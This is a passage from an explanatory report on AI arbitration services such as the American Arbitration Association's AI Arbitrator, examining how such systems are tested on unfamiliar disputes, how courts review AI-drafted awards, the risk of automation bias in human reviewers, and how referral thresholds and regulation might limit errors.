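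The car accident has none of these features, because the file supplies the law and that law settles the case. The reasonableness questions test imprecision, and Katz and Zamir's conflicts between rules and justice come close to incommensurability. The split appeals probably involve some of both. None of the experiments was designed to test facts that lawmakers had not anticipated, or a rule that changed after the model's training. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it can apply a known rule to new facts, but almost no evidence of how it would handle the London builder's £12,000 letter. The published results also come mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the judge experiments on the latest models of 2026, which could behave very differently, given the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

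An official exam in Poland came closer to testing models on a complete new dispute. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, a job that arbitration panels used to do. Candidates for membership answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B-v2.6, a Polish model, on the 2025 exam. The models could use a search system for Polish procurement law, which the researchers had tuned on five past exams.

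The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. Their problems included invented material, wrong citations and weak argument. A written judgment requires a candidate to find the relevant issues in a file and connect them to the law, whereas in the accident experiment the question was already isolated. A single exam case can't establish a failure rate. GPT-4.1 also did badly on the accident, so newer models might well pass the written judgment. But the contrast suggests that an institution should test its system on whole files, not only on the legal question a lawyer has extracted from them.

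Language models had seemed to grade fairly well in the researchers' preliminary trials on past papers, but on the real exam their marks for the written judgments often diverged from those of the official examiners. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check thousands of draft awards cheaply. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), models argued and decided 100 Chinese civil cases in stages, as in a real trial. This raised overall scores by between 1.6% and 7.5% compared with deciding directly from the facts, depending on which model acted as judge. Kimi-K2.5, which was also one of the judges, graded the decisions with the real judgments for comparison, but improvements this small could disappear if Chinese judges marked the same decisions.

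## What arbitration services that use AI have shown

Arbitration services receive whole case files from parties with money at stake, which most experiments lack. The best-documented service that uses AI is the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, open since November 2025. It shows that an institution can build a complete procedure around language models, but there is much less evidence on whether the awards are right. By March 2026 it had issued no awards, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026), partly because both parties have to agree to use it.

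### From the claim to the signed award

Suppose the builder and the bakery's owner agree to use the service for the $18,000 storeroom. Under the procedure Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* described in March 2026, the builder files a claim and pays $2,500 for administration and a human arbitrator. The owner has ten business days to respond, and a counterclaim costs another $2,500. The builder's main submission, the owner's response and the builder's reply then follow at ten-day intervals.

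Both sides upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises this material, and each party can correct the summary of its own case. The builder, for example, would want to check that it mentions the earlier payment for the window. The software also compiles a checklist for conflicts of interest. A human arbitrator then joins the case, and either side can object to the appointment, as National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) explains.

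Next, the AI summarises the whole dispute, with a timeline and the key issues, and both parties can comment on the summary. They don't see the steps that follow, which the association describes on its *AI Arbitrator* page. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyses those issues. The arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises if necessary, signs and issues. The parties can therefore correct a misreading of their case, but not a mistake in the analysis.

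Ordinary software faults can also affect an award. In July 2026 the association fixed one that let arbitrators move on to the sums of money before giving the required feedback on the key issues. Another had let the award step use an unfinished issue analysis. The association's *Release Notes* still listed known problems, including an issue analysis that sometimes fails to appear and a case page that may wrongly show that the claimant filed no position statement. Developers who tested only the model would miss these faults, which are unrelated to new kinds of dispute.

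### What the system took from past awards

In *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator* (2025), the American Arbitration Association announced that it had trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards, refined it with expert-labelled examples and given it a structured library of legal prompts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing. QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build the system.

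People use "trained on" loosely, so the phrase doesn't establish how the developers used the awards. They may have fine-tuned a model on them, which means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. They could instead have put the awards in a database that the system searches for similar cases, or lawyers could have read the awards and turned what they found into written instructions.

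The law firm Akin Gump uses the term "fine-tuned" in *International Arbitration* (2026), but only when describing the use of expert-labelled examples, for which the association itself says "refined". Other descriptions suggest that the system relies on written instructions. In a February 2026 interview, The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, described about 20 agents, each a model with a narrow job such as separating the claims or drafting the award. She said that the agents ultimately work from a handbook, but also that the association had trained them on historical cases.

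In *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* (2026), Diana Didia, the association's technology chief, mentions engineered prompts, defined collections of documents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Such a system could work with or without a fine-tuned model, so these details don't show whether the model's weights were changed.

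Either way, the system also gets legal patterns from outside the awards. The association contrasts the awards with generic legal texts, but The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that it built the system on OpenAI's models. Those models had already learned from a vast amount of general text.

The method affects what could go wrong in a new dispute. A fine-tuned model might have absorbed an unwritten shortcut from the awards, such as a link between business customers and strict enforcement. With a handbook, a lawyer could read the part on waiver and see whether it covers an owner who paid for one unsigned extra. But its writers presumably had familiar disputes in mind. Where the handbook has a gap, the system must rely on what the underlying model learned elsewhere, which could change when the association moves to a newer model. Didia therefore stresses that institutions must revalidate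 their systems after such upgrades.

The association refers to training on "actual arbitrator reasoning", but some American awards give no reasons, and the association didn't specify in its announcement how many of the 1,500 awards included them.

### A narrow range of disputes

At launch, the service accepted only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, and only if both sides opted in. The July 2026 release notes add that it handles only claims for money and that binding arbitration isn't available in California. They don't explain the California exclusion, though Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported in February that the state was moving towards barring arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

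These limits keep out many unfamiliar disputes. With only two parties, the AI doesn't have to divide the blame between an owner, an architect and three subcontractors. It can read written testimony, but it doesn't have to judge whether a witness on a video call is lying. If the parties find they need live testimony, McCormack expects the human arbitrator will probably take over, which is a simple form of referral. The opt-in rule may keep out more unfamiliar disputes, because a party whose case depends on an unusual argument has a reason to refuse.

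But the limits mostly concern the form of a dispute, and a small dispute argued on paper can still raise a new legal question. The storeroom claim meets all the limits, as does the harder version in which the owner paid for the window but insisted in the same email on signed orders from then on. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), the association warns that the service isn't yet suitable for complex or subjective cases. But someone has to notice that a case is legally difficult before they can apply that warning, and the difficulty may not be obvious at filing. McCormack accepts that some cases will always be new frontiers, such as the first disputes under a new statute.

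Good results within these limits would be weak evidence about disputes outside them, because a test measures performance only on the kinds of case it samples. A thousand sound awards on late steel deliveries would include no multi-party cases and no contested live testimony. They might not even be good evidence about the bakery case, if none involved waiver.

The service could also change the mix of disputes it receives. McCormack expects it to attract small claims that even large companies don't currently think worth bringing. McCormack also said that the number of parties filing without lawyers in the association's commercial and construction disputes doubled from January 2025 to January 2026, though a single month might be unusual. The 1,500 past awards probably came from disputes that were worth more and often had lawyers on both sides.

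Parties without lawyers may leave out the law that decides their case. According to Mondaq, the AI works only from the parties' submissions and its training. If neither the builder nor the owner cites *RJH Builders*, and the association's document collections don't include it, the AI would have to rely on what its underlying model learned about waiver in training, which may have ended before the 2026 decision. A human arbitrator who practises in New Hampshire would be more likely to know of the decision.

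### Savings and accuracy

The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and time savings of 20–25%. In October 2025, three weeks before the service opened, it reported cost savings of at least 35% and the same time savings from "early testing", so the figures can't originally have come from real cases. The association's page now gives them for commercial and construction cases together, although the FAQ on the same page attributes them to construction disputes.

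Akin Gump reported that the association projected a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised saving. It would be hard to achieve if the parties used all the time allowed, because ten business days for the response and three ten-day rounds of submissions take about 44 days before the arbitrator can review a draft.

None of these figures is evidence that the awards are correct. Writing an award takes no longer when the arbitrator overlooks waiver, and the savings from a cheaper procedure make up for little of the $18,000 that the builder wrongly loses.

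Neither the association's page nor its July release notes gives the number of cases decided, the share of drafts that arbitrators changed, or how often the drafts match what arbitrators decide unaided. When The Verge interviewed McCormack in February, the system had one case. Even a run of successes wouldn't prove much at first. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n unrelated awards in a row are all correct is

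(1 − p)^n

The association could issue 30 faultless awards with a system that gets nearly one dispute in ten wrong, because the chance of 30 faultless awards falls below 5% only if the error rate is above about 9.5%. By the same 5% threshold, one faultless award would be compatible with an error rate of up to 95%.

McCormack said that John Choi, a law professor and technologist from outside the association, had measured the system's performance against a human baseline. McCormack called the results "excellent", and the association was preparing a white paper at the time. The weight these results deserve depends on whether the test cases were among the 1,500 awards, how far they differed from those awards, and what the human baseline was. A baseline of one recorded award per case couldn't show whether the AI disagreed with arbitrators more than they disagreed with each other. To show that,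 the test would need several arbitrators to decide each case independently.

*The AI Arbitrator: A Worthwhile Experiment* (2026), a comment piece on the association's website, leaves open whether AI can yet decide any type of arbitral dispute and argues that the only way to find out is to try. But ordinary use of the service is a poor experiment because the arbitrator sees the AI's analysis before deciding. A match between the AI's draft and the final award therefore doesn't show what the arbitrator would have decided alone. The association could test this by giving some of the same files to a second arbitrator who never sees the draft.

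### Moving beyond construction

The association planned to add other industries, other types of dispute and larger claims during 2026. In mid-May the service still took only construction disputes, but the association now also offers it for commercial cases, with the same limits of two parties and documents only. The association's page doesn't mention a move to larger claims, and an earlier explainer, *AI Arbitration Explained*, described large claims as unsuitable for the process.

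Commercial disputes cover a much broader range than construction disputes. In February, McCormack suggested that the system could suit disputes between an energy company and its suppliers, or between hospitals and insurers over payment. What the system learned about change orders might help with a supplier who ignored a similar formality, but it would help little in deciding whether an insurance policy covers a treatment. Lawyers could write new chapters for these disputes if the system relies mainly on a handbook, but if it relies on fine-tuning, the developers would need suitable awards from each new field.

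The association says in the description of its video *AI Arbitrator: Guardrails and Oversight* that it evaluates the system's reliability and looks for bias to support expansion into further industries. This is sensible, but a hospital deciding whether to opt in would need the results for disputes like its own.

### The Resolution Simulator and aiADR

In March 2026 the association announced the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision based on that party's own submissions. It uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. Parties can use the result to plan their strategy or decide whether to settle. The PR Newswire announcement (2026) lists commercial and construction disputes, while the version on the association's website (2026) mentions only construction.

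If a submission is one-sided, the simulation based on it will be too. The bakery's owner might describe the missing signature in detail and forget the payment for the window, while the builder might do the reverse. Each could then win their own simulation. The association could measure how often this happens by running the tool separately on each side's papers from finished cases. If it happens often, users should put little trust in a favourable forecast.

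The simulator could also help parties settle clear cases and adapt to the AI Arbitrator, because they can test different wordings on the same reasoning before they file.

A Canadian service, as its provider describes it, gives the AI a larger role. ADR Chambers (2026), a dispute resolution company in Toronto, launched aiADR in August for disputes over small sums. The company says the AI identifies the issues, makes findings of fact and law, and reaches a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound before the company releases it. The parties pay a fixed fee, and the process takes less than two months.

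The two systems may differ less in practice than these descriptions suggest, because both write a complete award for a human to review. The American Arbitration Association still insists that its AI doesn't decide cases. The clearest difference is that the association's arbitrator also edits the issues and comments on the analysis before the AI drafts the award. An arbitrator who sees only a finished award has fewer chances to notice that the AI has framed the dispute wrongly.

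The two organisations also describe different sources for their systems' legal knowledge. ADR Chambers familiarised aiADR with Canadian case law, which usually includes reasons and, unlike confidential awards, can be inspected. But many published judgments concern disputes that were worth taking to court, so the small claims that aiADR is meant for may be different. The launch announcement contains no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how well the system handles that difference. Broyde and Mei's argument about party choice would allow a service with no human arbitrator, but neither organisation has introduced one.

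### Whether past awards crowd out new arguments

Omer Er, a partner at the law firm Michelman & Robinson, warned in Mealey's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* that a system trained on past awards could entrench their arbitrators' biases and habits, and suppress legal arguments that the awards don't contain. Er therefore thinks the human arbitrator must actively edit the AI's reasoning instead of just endorsing it. Er still considers small and medium construction claims decided on documents a sound place to start.

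Suppose the bakery's owner tapped "approve" on the storeroom in a project management app, and the builder argues that this counts as a signature. No past award deals with such an app. The AI might leave the argument out of its summary, but the builder would see the omission and could point it out. The greater danger is that the AI lists the argument correctly but later treats the approval as another informal message and rejects it because text messages weren't enough in past awards. The builder wouldn't see that analysis, so only the arbitrator could correct it.

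The association responds to general concerns about mistakes by saying that a human arbitrator decides every case and is responsible for correcting any errors before issuing the award. This is a real safeguard if the arbitrator goes back to the builder's submission and considers the argument afresh, but a weaker one if the arbitrator checks only whether the draft is coherent, because a coherent draft can still wrongly reject a new argument. Mondaq noted in March 2026 that the association had not published firm guidance on how thoroughly arbitrators must review the submissions and the draft.

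Er's criticism is a prediction made before the system had decided anything. It may be too pessimistic, especially if the awards were mainly used to write a handbook with instructions for the AI to consider each argument on its merits. Human arbitrators can also be impatient with new arguments, particularly in an $18,000 dispute. The association could test the prediction by adding to old case files an argument that no past award contains but that a panel of arbitrators agrees should change the result. If the AI kept reaching the old result in its drafts, Er would have been right.

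## Why trust in automated awards depends on new cases

The builder and the bakery's owner have to decide whether to trust an AI arbitrator before they see its award. The argument that their trust should depend on tests with new disputes has four steps:

1. Every dispute differs in some way from the ones the system learned from.
2. Courts rarely review whether an award is right, so a mistake will usually stand.
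3. The parties usually can't establish for themselves whether the AI's answer is right.
4. They should therefore trust the system only as far as there is evidence that it decides unseen disputes correctly.

Some differences are trivial, and a good score on familiar disputes is good evidence for a party with a familiar dispute. But the parties may not know whether theirs is familiar. They may sometimes be able to check the answer. A construction lawyer who knows *RJH Builders* might see that an award has ignored waiver, though a builder without a lawyer probably wouldn't. Even then, noticing the mistake doesn't by itself recover the $18,000.

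AI results in mathematics require much less trust. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems and wrote some of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody needs to know how often a system that writes such proofs is right, because the checker tests each proof. Even a system that failed on nine problems out of ten would be useful, since the checker would reject the failed proofs.

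A program can check parts of an award, such as the interest on a late payment. A lawyer could also write the waiver rule in a formal language. But someone would still have to decide whether one payment for a window amounts to repeatedly ignoring the change order procedure, and no proof checker can settle that. Without a way to check the individual answer, the parties have to rely on the system's record, and that record helps them only if it includes disputes like theirs.

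### What a court can correct

Suppose the AI has learned the shortcut that builders lose against business customers, and drafts an award in favor of the bakery's owner. The draft cites the signature clause and *Kinetic Systems*, both real, and describes the payment for the window as a one-off. The human arbitrator finds this persuasive and signs. Suppose also that the New Hampshire courts would have found waiver, so the award is wrong. The Federal Arbitration Act lets the builder ask a court to set it aside on four grounds.

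| Ground | The storeroom award |
|---|---|
| Corruption, fraud or undue means | The owner won without cheating |
| An evidently partial or corrupt arbitrator | The arbitrator had no connection to either side |
| Misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence | The arbitrator accepted all the evidence |
| Exceeding the arbitrator's powers, or failing to make a definite award | The contract sent this dispute to arbitration, and the award clearly rejects the claim |

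None of them fits. Some US courts also set aside awards made in "manifest disregard" of the law, but that generally requires an arbitrator who knew the rule and refused to apply it. Another Mondaq article explains that, under several of the American Arbitration Association's rules, arbitrators can correct clerical, typographical, technical or computational errors in an award but can't decide the merits again. The builder could get a multiplication error fixed but not a misapplied rule.

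International awards face similar limits. Akin Gump suggests that a losing party might argue under the New York Convention that an award drafted with AI was not "made by arbitrators", or that it is contrary to public policy. The first argument is about who made the decision, not whether it was right. Courts tend to interpret the public policy ground narrowly.

A Canadian case shows how narrowly courts review awards and what kind of challenge can succeed. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. A care provider had claimed about $1.2 million in back payments from a public health body. The arbitrator dismissed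 the claim because notice of the disagreement came long after the contract's 90-day limit. The award cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the decisions and the earlier award didn't exist.

These were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's reasoning. The Quebec Superior Court concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision and failed to check the result, so the parties hadn't received the procedure they had agreed to. It set the award aside for that reason. It had no power to set the award aside for being wrong, because Quebec's list of grounds is closed and even a "legally tenuous" award can stand. A mistake about a mandatory rule of public policy isn't enough unless the outcome conflicts with fundamental principles. The use of AI is not on the list, and the judge noted that minimal use, or use on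 a minor issue, might not justify annulment.

The arbitrator may have got the law right, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract clause that required a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. The Quebec award was overturned because its citations were fictitious, even though its result was defensible. The award against the bakery's builder cites real sources, so it would probably be upheld.

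As language models invent fewer authorities, losing parties will have fewer obvious errors to point to. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI without clear signs such as hallucinations. Citing a real case for something it doesn't support is already common. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include this error.

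In the United States, the best-known challenge ended before the court reached the AI question. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the claimant had lost an arbitration against the video game company and alleged that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the winter holidays, and the petition alleged misconduct and exceeding powers. In filings quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim* (2025), the claimant pointed to statements in the award that nobody had made in the arbitration, such as that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror content. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the wording suggested AI. Valve replied that ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph was the only purported evidence of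 AI use.

A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 because, as Bloomberg Government reported, it raised no federal question and the sum in dispute was below $75,000. The bakery's builder would also fall short of that threshold and have to go to a state court.

### Whether consent is enough

Broyde and Mei would reply that the parties chose this procedure. If two businesses prefer a cheap AI decision to a slow human one, courts and researchers have no obvious reason to object. However, whether US law allows a fully automated award is disputed. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) concludes that under the Federal Arbitration Act as it stands, courts can't enforce an award made without human involvement. Current services avoid this problem by having a human arbitrator review each award.

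Even if Broyde and Mei are right about the law, consent establishes only that the parties accepted a risk. It doesn't reduce the risk, and they may not know how large it is. With the invented error rates used earlier, 3% on familiar disputes and 30% on unfamiliar ones, a party might accept the 5.7% average but refuse if it knew its own dispute was unfamiliar. Parties who agree to arbitration through a clause in a building contract don't yet have a dispute to classify. Broyde and Mei call for empirical comparisons of AI and human arbitration, and parties would learn from the results what they are agreeing to.

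It can also be unclear what the parties consented to. The agreement in *LaPaglia* called for a neutral arbitrator, a written decision and a statement of reasons, and the claimant argued that this meant reasons from a human. Gorer (2026) explains in *AI Arbitration* that both parties must opt in to the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, so the Association largely avoids that argument. Consent would carry the most weight if the parties opted in after the dispute arose and had seen error rates for disputes like theirs.

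### Comparing AI with human arbitrators

Another reply is that human decision-makers also make mistakes, so it's unfair to demand perfection from an AI. The premise is well supported. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had ruled for the creditor by default judgment, the usual result when the debtor doesn't respond. In 4% of cases a major defect should have prevented any judgment, in 10% the judgment should have been smaller, and in 32% there were errors that the creditor should have corrected before the judgment. The court's research attorneys had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

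Arbitrators also disagree with one another. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* notes that parties put much of their effort and money into choosing the tribunal because different arbitrators can reach different results on the same law and facts. In the Quebec case, the losing side pointed to another arbitrator who had decided the same issue differently.

So AI arbitrators should be compared with human ones, which is a reason to test them on new disputes. Suppose human arbitrators err on 10% of disputes, whether familiar or not. An AI that errs on 5.7% overall looks better, but it errs on 3% of familiar disputes and 30% of unfamiliar ones. An institution that compared only the averages would send the London builder with the £12,000 letter to the worse decision-maker for that dispute.

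Institutions have little data on their arbitrators' errors, but they could collect some. In Los Angeles, trained law students audited cases using written guidelines and spent about 14 minutes on each. An arbitration institution could have experienced lawyers audit its closed files in a similar way. The lawyers would sometimes disagree, because whether a party waived a right is more open to interpretation than whether a file contains a signed declaration. The cases they disagreed on would be of little use for calculating an error rate.

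### Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

Supporters of the AI Arbitrator rely heavily on the human who signs the award. In a comment piece on the association's website, Troutman Pepper Locke acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the drafts, but predicts that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they are part of an important experiment. Gorer worries that arbitrators could become reviewers of a machine's output instead of independent decision-makers. Psychologists call this danger automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and discount evidence against it.

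Some results from courts are encouraging. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks a debt case against seven legal requirements and cites the relevant passages in the file. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, some of whom received an AI assistant and training in how to use it. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases, about 6.3% more at the median level of exposure, and appeals fell slightly.

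Neither study closely matches the review of a draft award. The Los Angeles assistant answered the same seven questions in every case. The Pakistani judges mainly used their assistant to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, so they usually weren't reviewing a complete decision from an AI. Appeals are also an indirect measure of mistakes, because a party may accept a wrong judgment when an appeal costs too much.

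Evidence on whether judges rely too much on AI is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds no sign that judges over-rely on tools for estimating the risk of reoffending. In one study it cites, the tools' influence on judges declined over time. But a risk score is easier to disregard than twelve pages of fluent reasoning with a proposed result, and some judges have relied too much on generated text. According to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotes and other errors.

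The most worrying figures come from a medical study. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers that 46 physicians gave alone with those they gave after seeing a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the advice. But when a physician had answered correctly alone and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it had one. The questions with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. The result may still matter for arbitration because draft awards normally come with citations.

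Worledge and colleagues added citations for the opposite reason, to help users catch mistakes. Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger probably depends on what the citation can prove. A quotation from a bank statement can settle whether the statement gives the date of the last payment, but an accurate citation to *Kinetic Systems* may not settle whether the bakery's owner waived the procedure. A reviewer who confirms that the case exists may still think the checking is done. If so, citations would help least in unfamiliar disputes, where the AI is most likely to have chosen the wrong precedent.

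Effort also affects how well people review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. An arbitrator who rejects the central reasoning of a draft award has to rewrite most of it, often for a modest fee. An institution could reduce the temptation to accept a flawed draft by having arbitrators record a provisional decision before they see the draft, and by including drafts with deliberate mistakes in their training.

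Arbitrators who rarely reason through a dispute alone might also lose the skill they need to review one. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 law students that gives some reason for optimism. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early in a sequence of legal tasks did better later, even without it. But the trial covered only one sequence of tasks, so its results may not hold for arbitrators who spend years signing drafts.

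### What makes people accept AI decisions

People seem to find human review reassuring whether or not it is thorough. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some read about a human decision-maker, some about an algorithm and some about a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed the difference, even when the reviewer did very little, though only partly among Black liberals.

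Chen and colleagues warn that this could lead to "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. An institution could therefore win the public's trust by adding a person's signature, without making its awards more accurate. But the participants were judging other people's cases, and a company with $18,000 at stake might scrutinize the process more closely. Getting both sides to opt in has been difficult, which suggests that many parties are cautious, although some may refuse because they benefit from delay.

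### Referring disputes to a human

An institution can let the AI handle the disputes it is fit to decide and refer the others to a human, who should ideally start without the AI's draft. The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The system estimates the probability that its answer is right, and the institution refers every dispute in which the estimate is below, say, 90%. The institution can also refer disputes that look unlike past ones, even if the estimate is high.

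The invented docket of 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar disputes illustrates the effect of referral. Suppose the institution refers 10% of the familiar disputes and 80% of the unfamiliar ones. The AI then decides 81 familiar disputes, with about 2.4 errors, and 2 unfamiliar ones, with about 0.6 errors. Its error rate is 3.0 out of 83, or about 3.7%. The table also shows a docket split evenly between the two kinds.

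| Familiar / unfamiliar | Referral | Decided by the AI | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | None | 100 | 5.7% |
| 90 / 10 | 10% / 80% | 83 | 3.7% |
| 50 / 50 | None | 100 | 16.5% |
| 50 / 50 | 10% / 80% | 55 | 7.9% |

With the even split, the AI decides barely half the disputes, and its error rate is still more than twice as high as on the original docket. A jump in an institution's referral rate is therefore a reason to suspect that the mix of disputes has changed.

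Developers can plot the AI's error rate against the share of disputes it decides. If the system's confidence is informative, the error rate falls as the confidence threshold rises and the AI decides fewer disputes. If the curve is flat, referring disputes by confidence works no better than referring them at random, which would leave the average error rate at 5.7%.

The best threshold depends on how much a wrong award costs compared with a referral. On the 90/10 docket, referral sends 17 disputes to humans and prevents about 2.7 AI errors. If each referral costs $2,500 and the humans make no mistakes, referral pays for itself when an error costs more than about $16,000, so it would barely be worthwhile for disputes like the storeroom. If the humans err on 10% of the disputes they receive, referral prevents only about one error overall, and the break-even point rises to about $44,000. Referral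 prevents so few errors in this case because nine of the 17 disputes are familiar, and the AI was better than the humans on those. For small claims, it therefore matters more to detect unfamiliar disputes accurately than to set a strict threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the AI errs on 30% of the unfamiliar disputes it keeps, but the disputes that pass a confidence threshold might be the ones in which it is confidently wrong. If it got both of the remaining unfamiliar disputes wrong, the error rate would be 5.3%, and referral would have achieved very little.

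### Why a system can be confident and wrong

Bench-Capon's 1993 experiment shows how a system can be well calibrated on its training claims but overconfident on new ones. A network that had perfectly learned four of the six conditions for the benefit, but not age or distance, would accept 1,225 of the 2,400 training claims, and 1,200 of those would be valid. If it were well calibrated, meaning that it was right 90% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, it would report about 98% confidence whenever a claim met those four conditions. If it then received 100 new claims, of which 50 met every condition and 50 failed only on distance, it would accept all 100 with about 98% confidence, and 50 of those decisions would be wrong.

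The confidence figure was accurate for the old mix of claims, but it can't reflect a condition the network never learned. A classifier that gives no weight to late notice would likewise give its highest confidence score to a claim from a builder who gave notice late but did everything else right.

Detecting unfamiliar disputes is a partial remedy. A model that distinguishes old submissions from new ones would probably flag a dispute in which an owner tapped "approve" in an app, because no past submission mentions this. It would probably miss a strong claim with late notice, because each fact is common and only the combination is rare. It might also flag the bakery dispute for its ovens and flour, which have no legal significance. Comparing factors instead of words would avoid that mistake, but referring every new combination of factors to a human could be expensive. In the earlier example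 with ten factors and 200 awards, 824 of the 1,024 possible disputes would be referred. A more practical rule might be to refer disputes in which no precedent forces an outcome under the reason model.

Few researchers have tested whether AI systems hold back on legal questions when they should, and the results so far cover only parts of disputes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked chatbots about Indian contract law and counted the wrong verdicts they gave with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This high-confidence error rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI frequently applied rules that an amendment had replaced, with an average confidence of 9.1. A threshold based on a chatbot's stated confidence would let many of these errors through.

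*Commit or Abstain?* tested what models do when the right authority is missing. In 1,670 of its 5,314 questions about the holding of a cited case, it replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six generative language models wrongly picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might have reduced these errors. But an AI arbitrator could make a similar mistake if its library lacked *RJH Builders* and it relied on *Kinetic Systems* as the closest match.

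The experiment also included four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions with no right one, compared with 38% for the best generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Jev also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini, Jev avoided about 130 wrong picks where no holding was right, but it abstained needlessly more than 650 additional times. It worked better to accept a generative model's answer only when a decision model agreed, which cut the generative model's wrong citations by half. An institution could apply the same check to the precedents in a draft award.

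### What institutions and regulators require

The American Arbitration Association has published standards for using AI in dispute resolution. Mondaq lists six principles: human-centred values, privacy and security, accuracy and reliability, explainability and transparency, accountability, and adaptability. Under the standards, arbitrators should review the evidence directly, check AI output against trusted materials, and evaluate each dispute in its own context. An arbitrator who did this would have a good chance of catching the mistake about waiver. But the standards don't clearly explain how a party could prove that an arbitrator had ignored them, or whether the remedy would be a new arbitrator, a correction or the annulment of the award.

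The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they are used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. An AI that drafts binding awards seems to fit that description. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* suggests that the high-risk label might be expected to limit the spread of such tools in European courts, but observes that judicial AI has arrived anyway.

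Under Article 15 of the Act, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate throughout its life, and its developer must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting where customers will use the system. A developer with only New Hampshire awards would have trouble meeting that requirement for disputes in Dublin. Article 14 covers human oversight, and *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) points out that this provision specifically addresses automation bias.

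An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for this group of systems. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy for awards and doesn't expressly require separate figures for unfamiliar disputes, so a developer might comply by publishing one average. Parties can ask for more before they opt in, including the system's error rate on disputes like theirs, how many such disputes the developer tested it on, and how often it refers them to a human.
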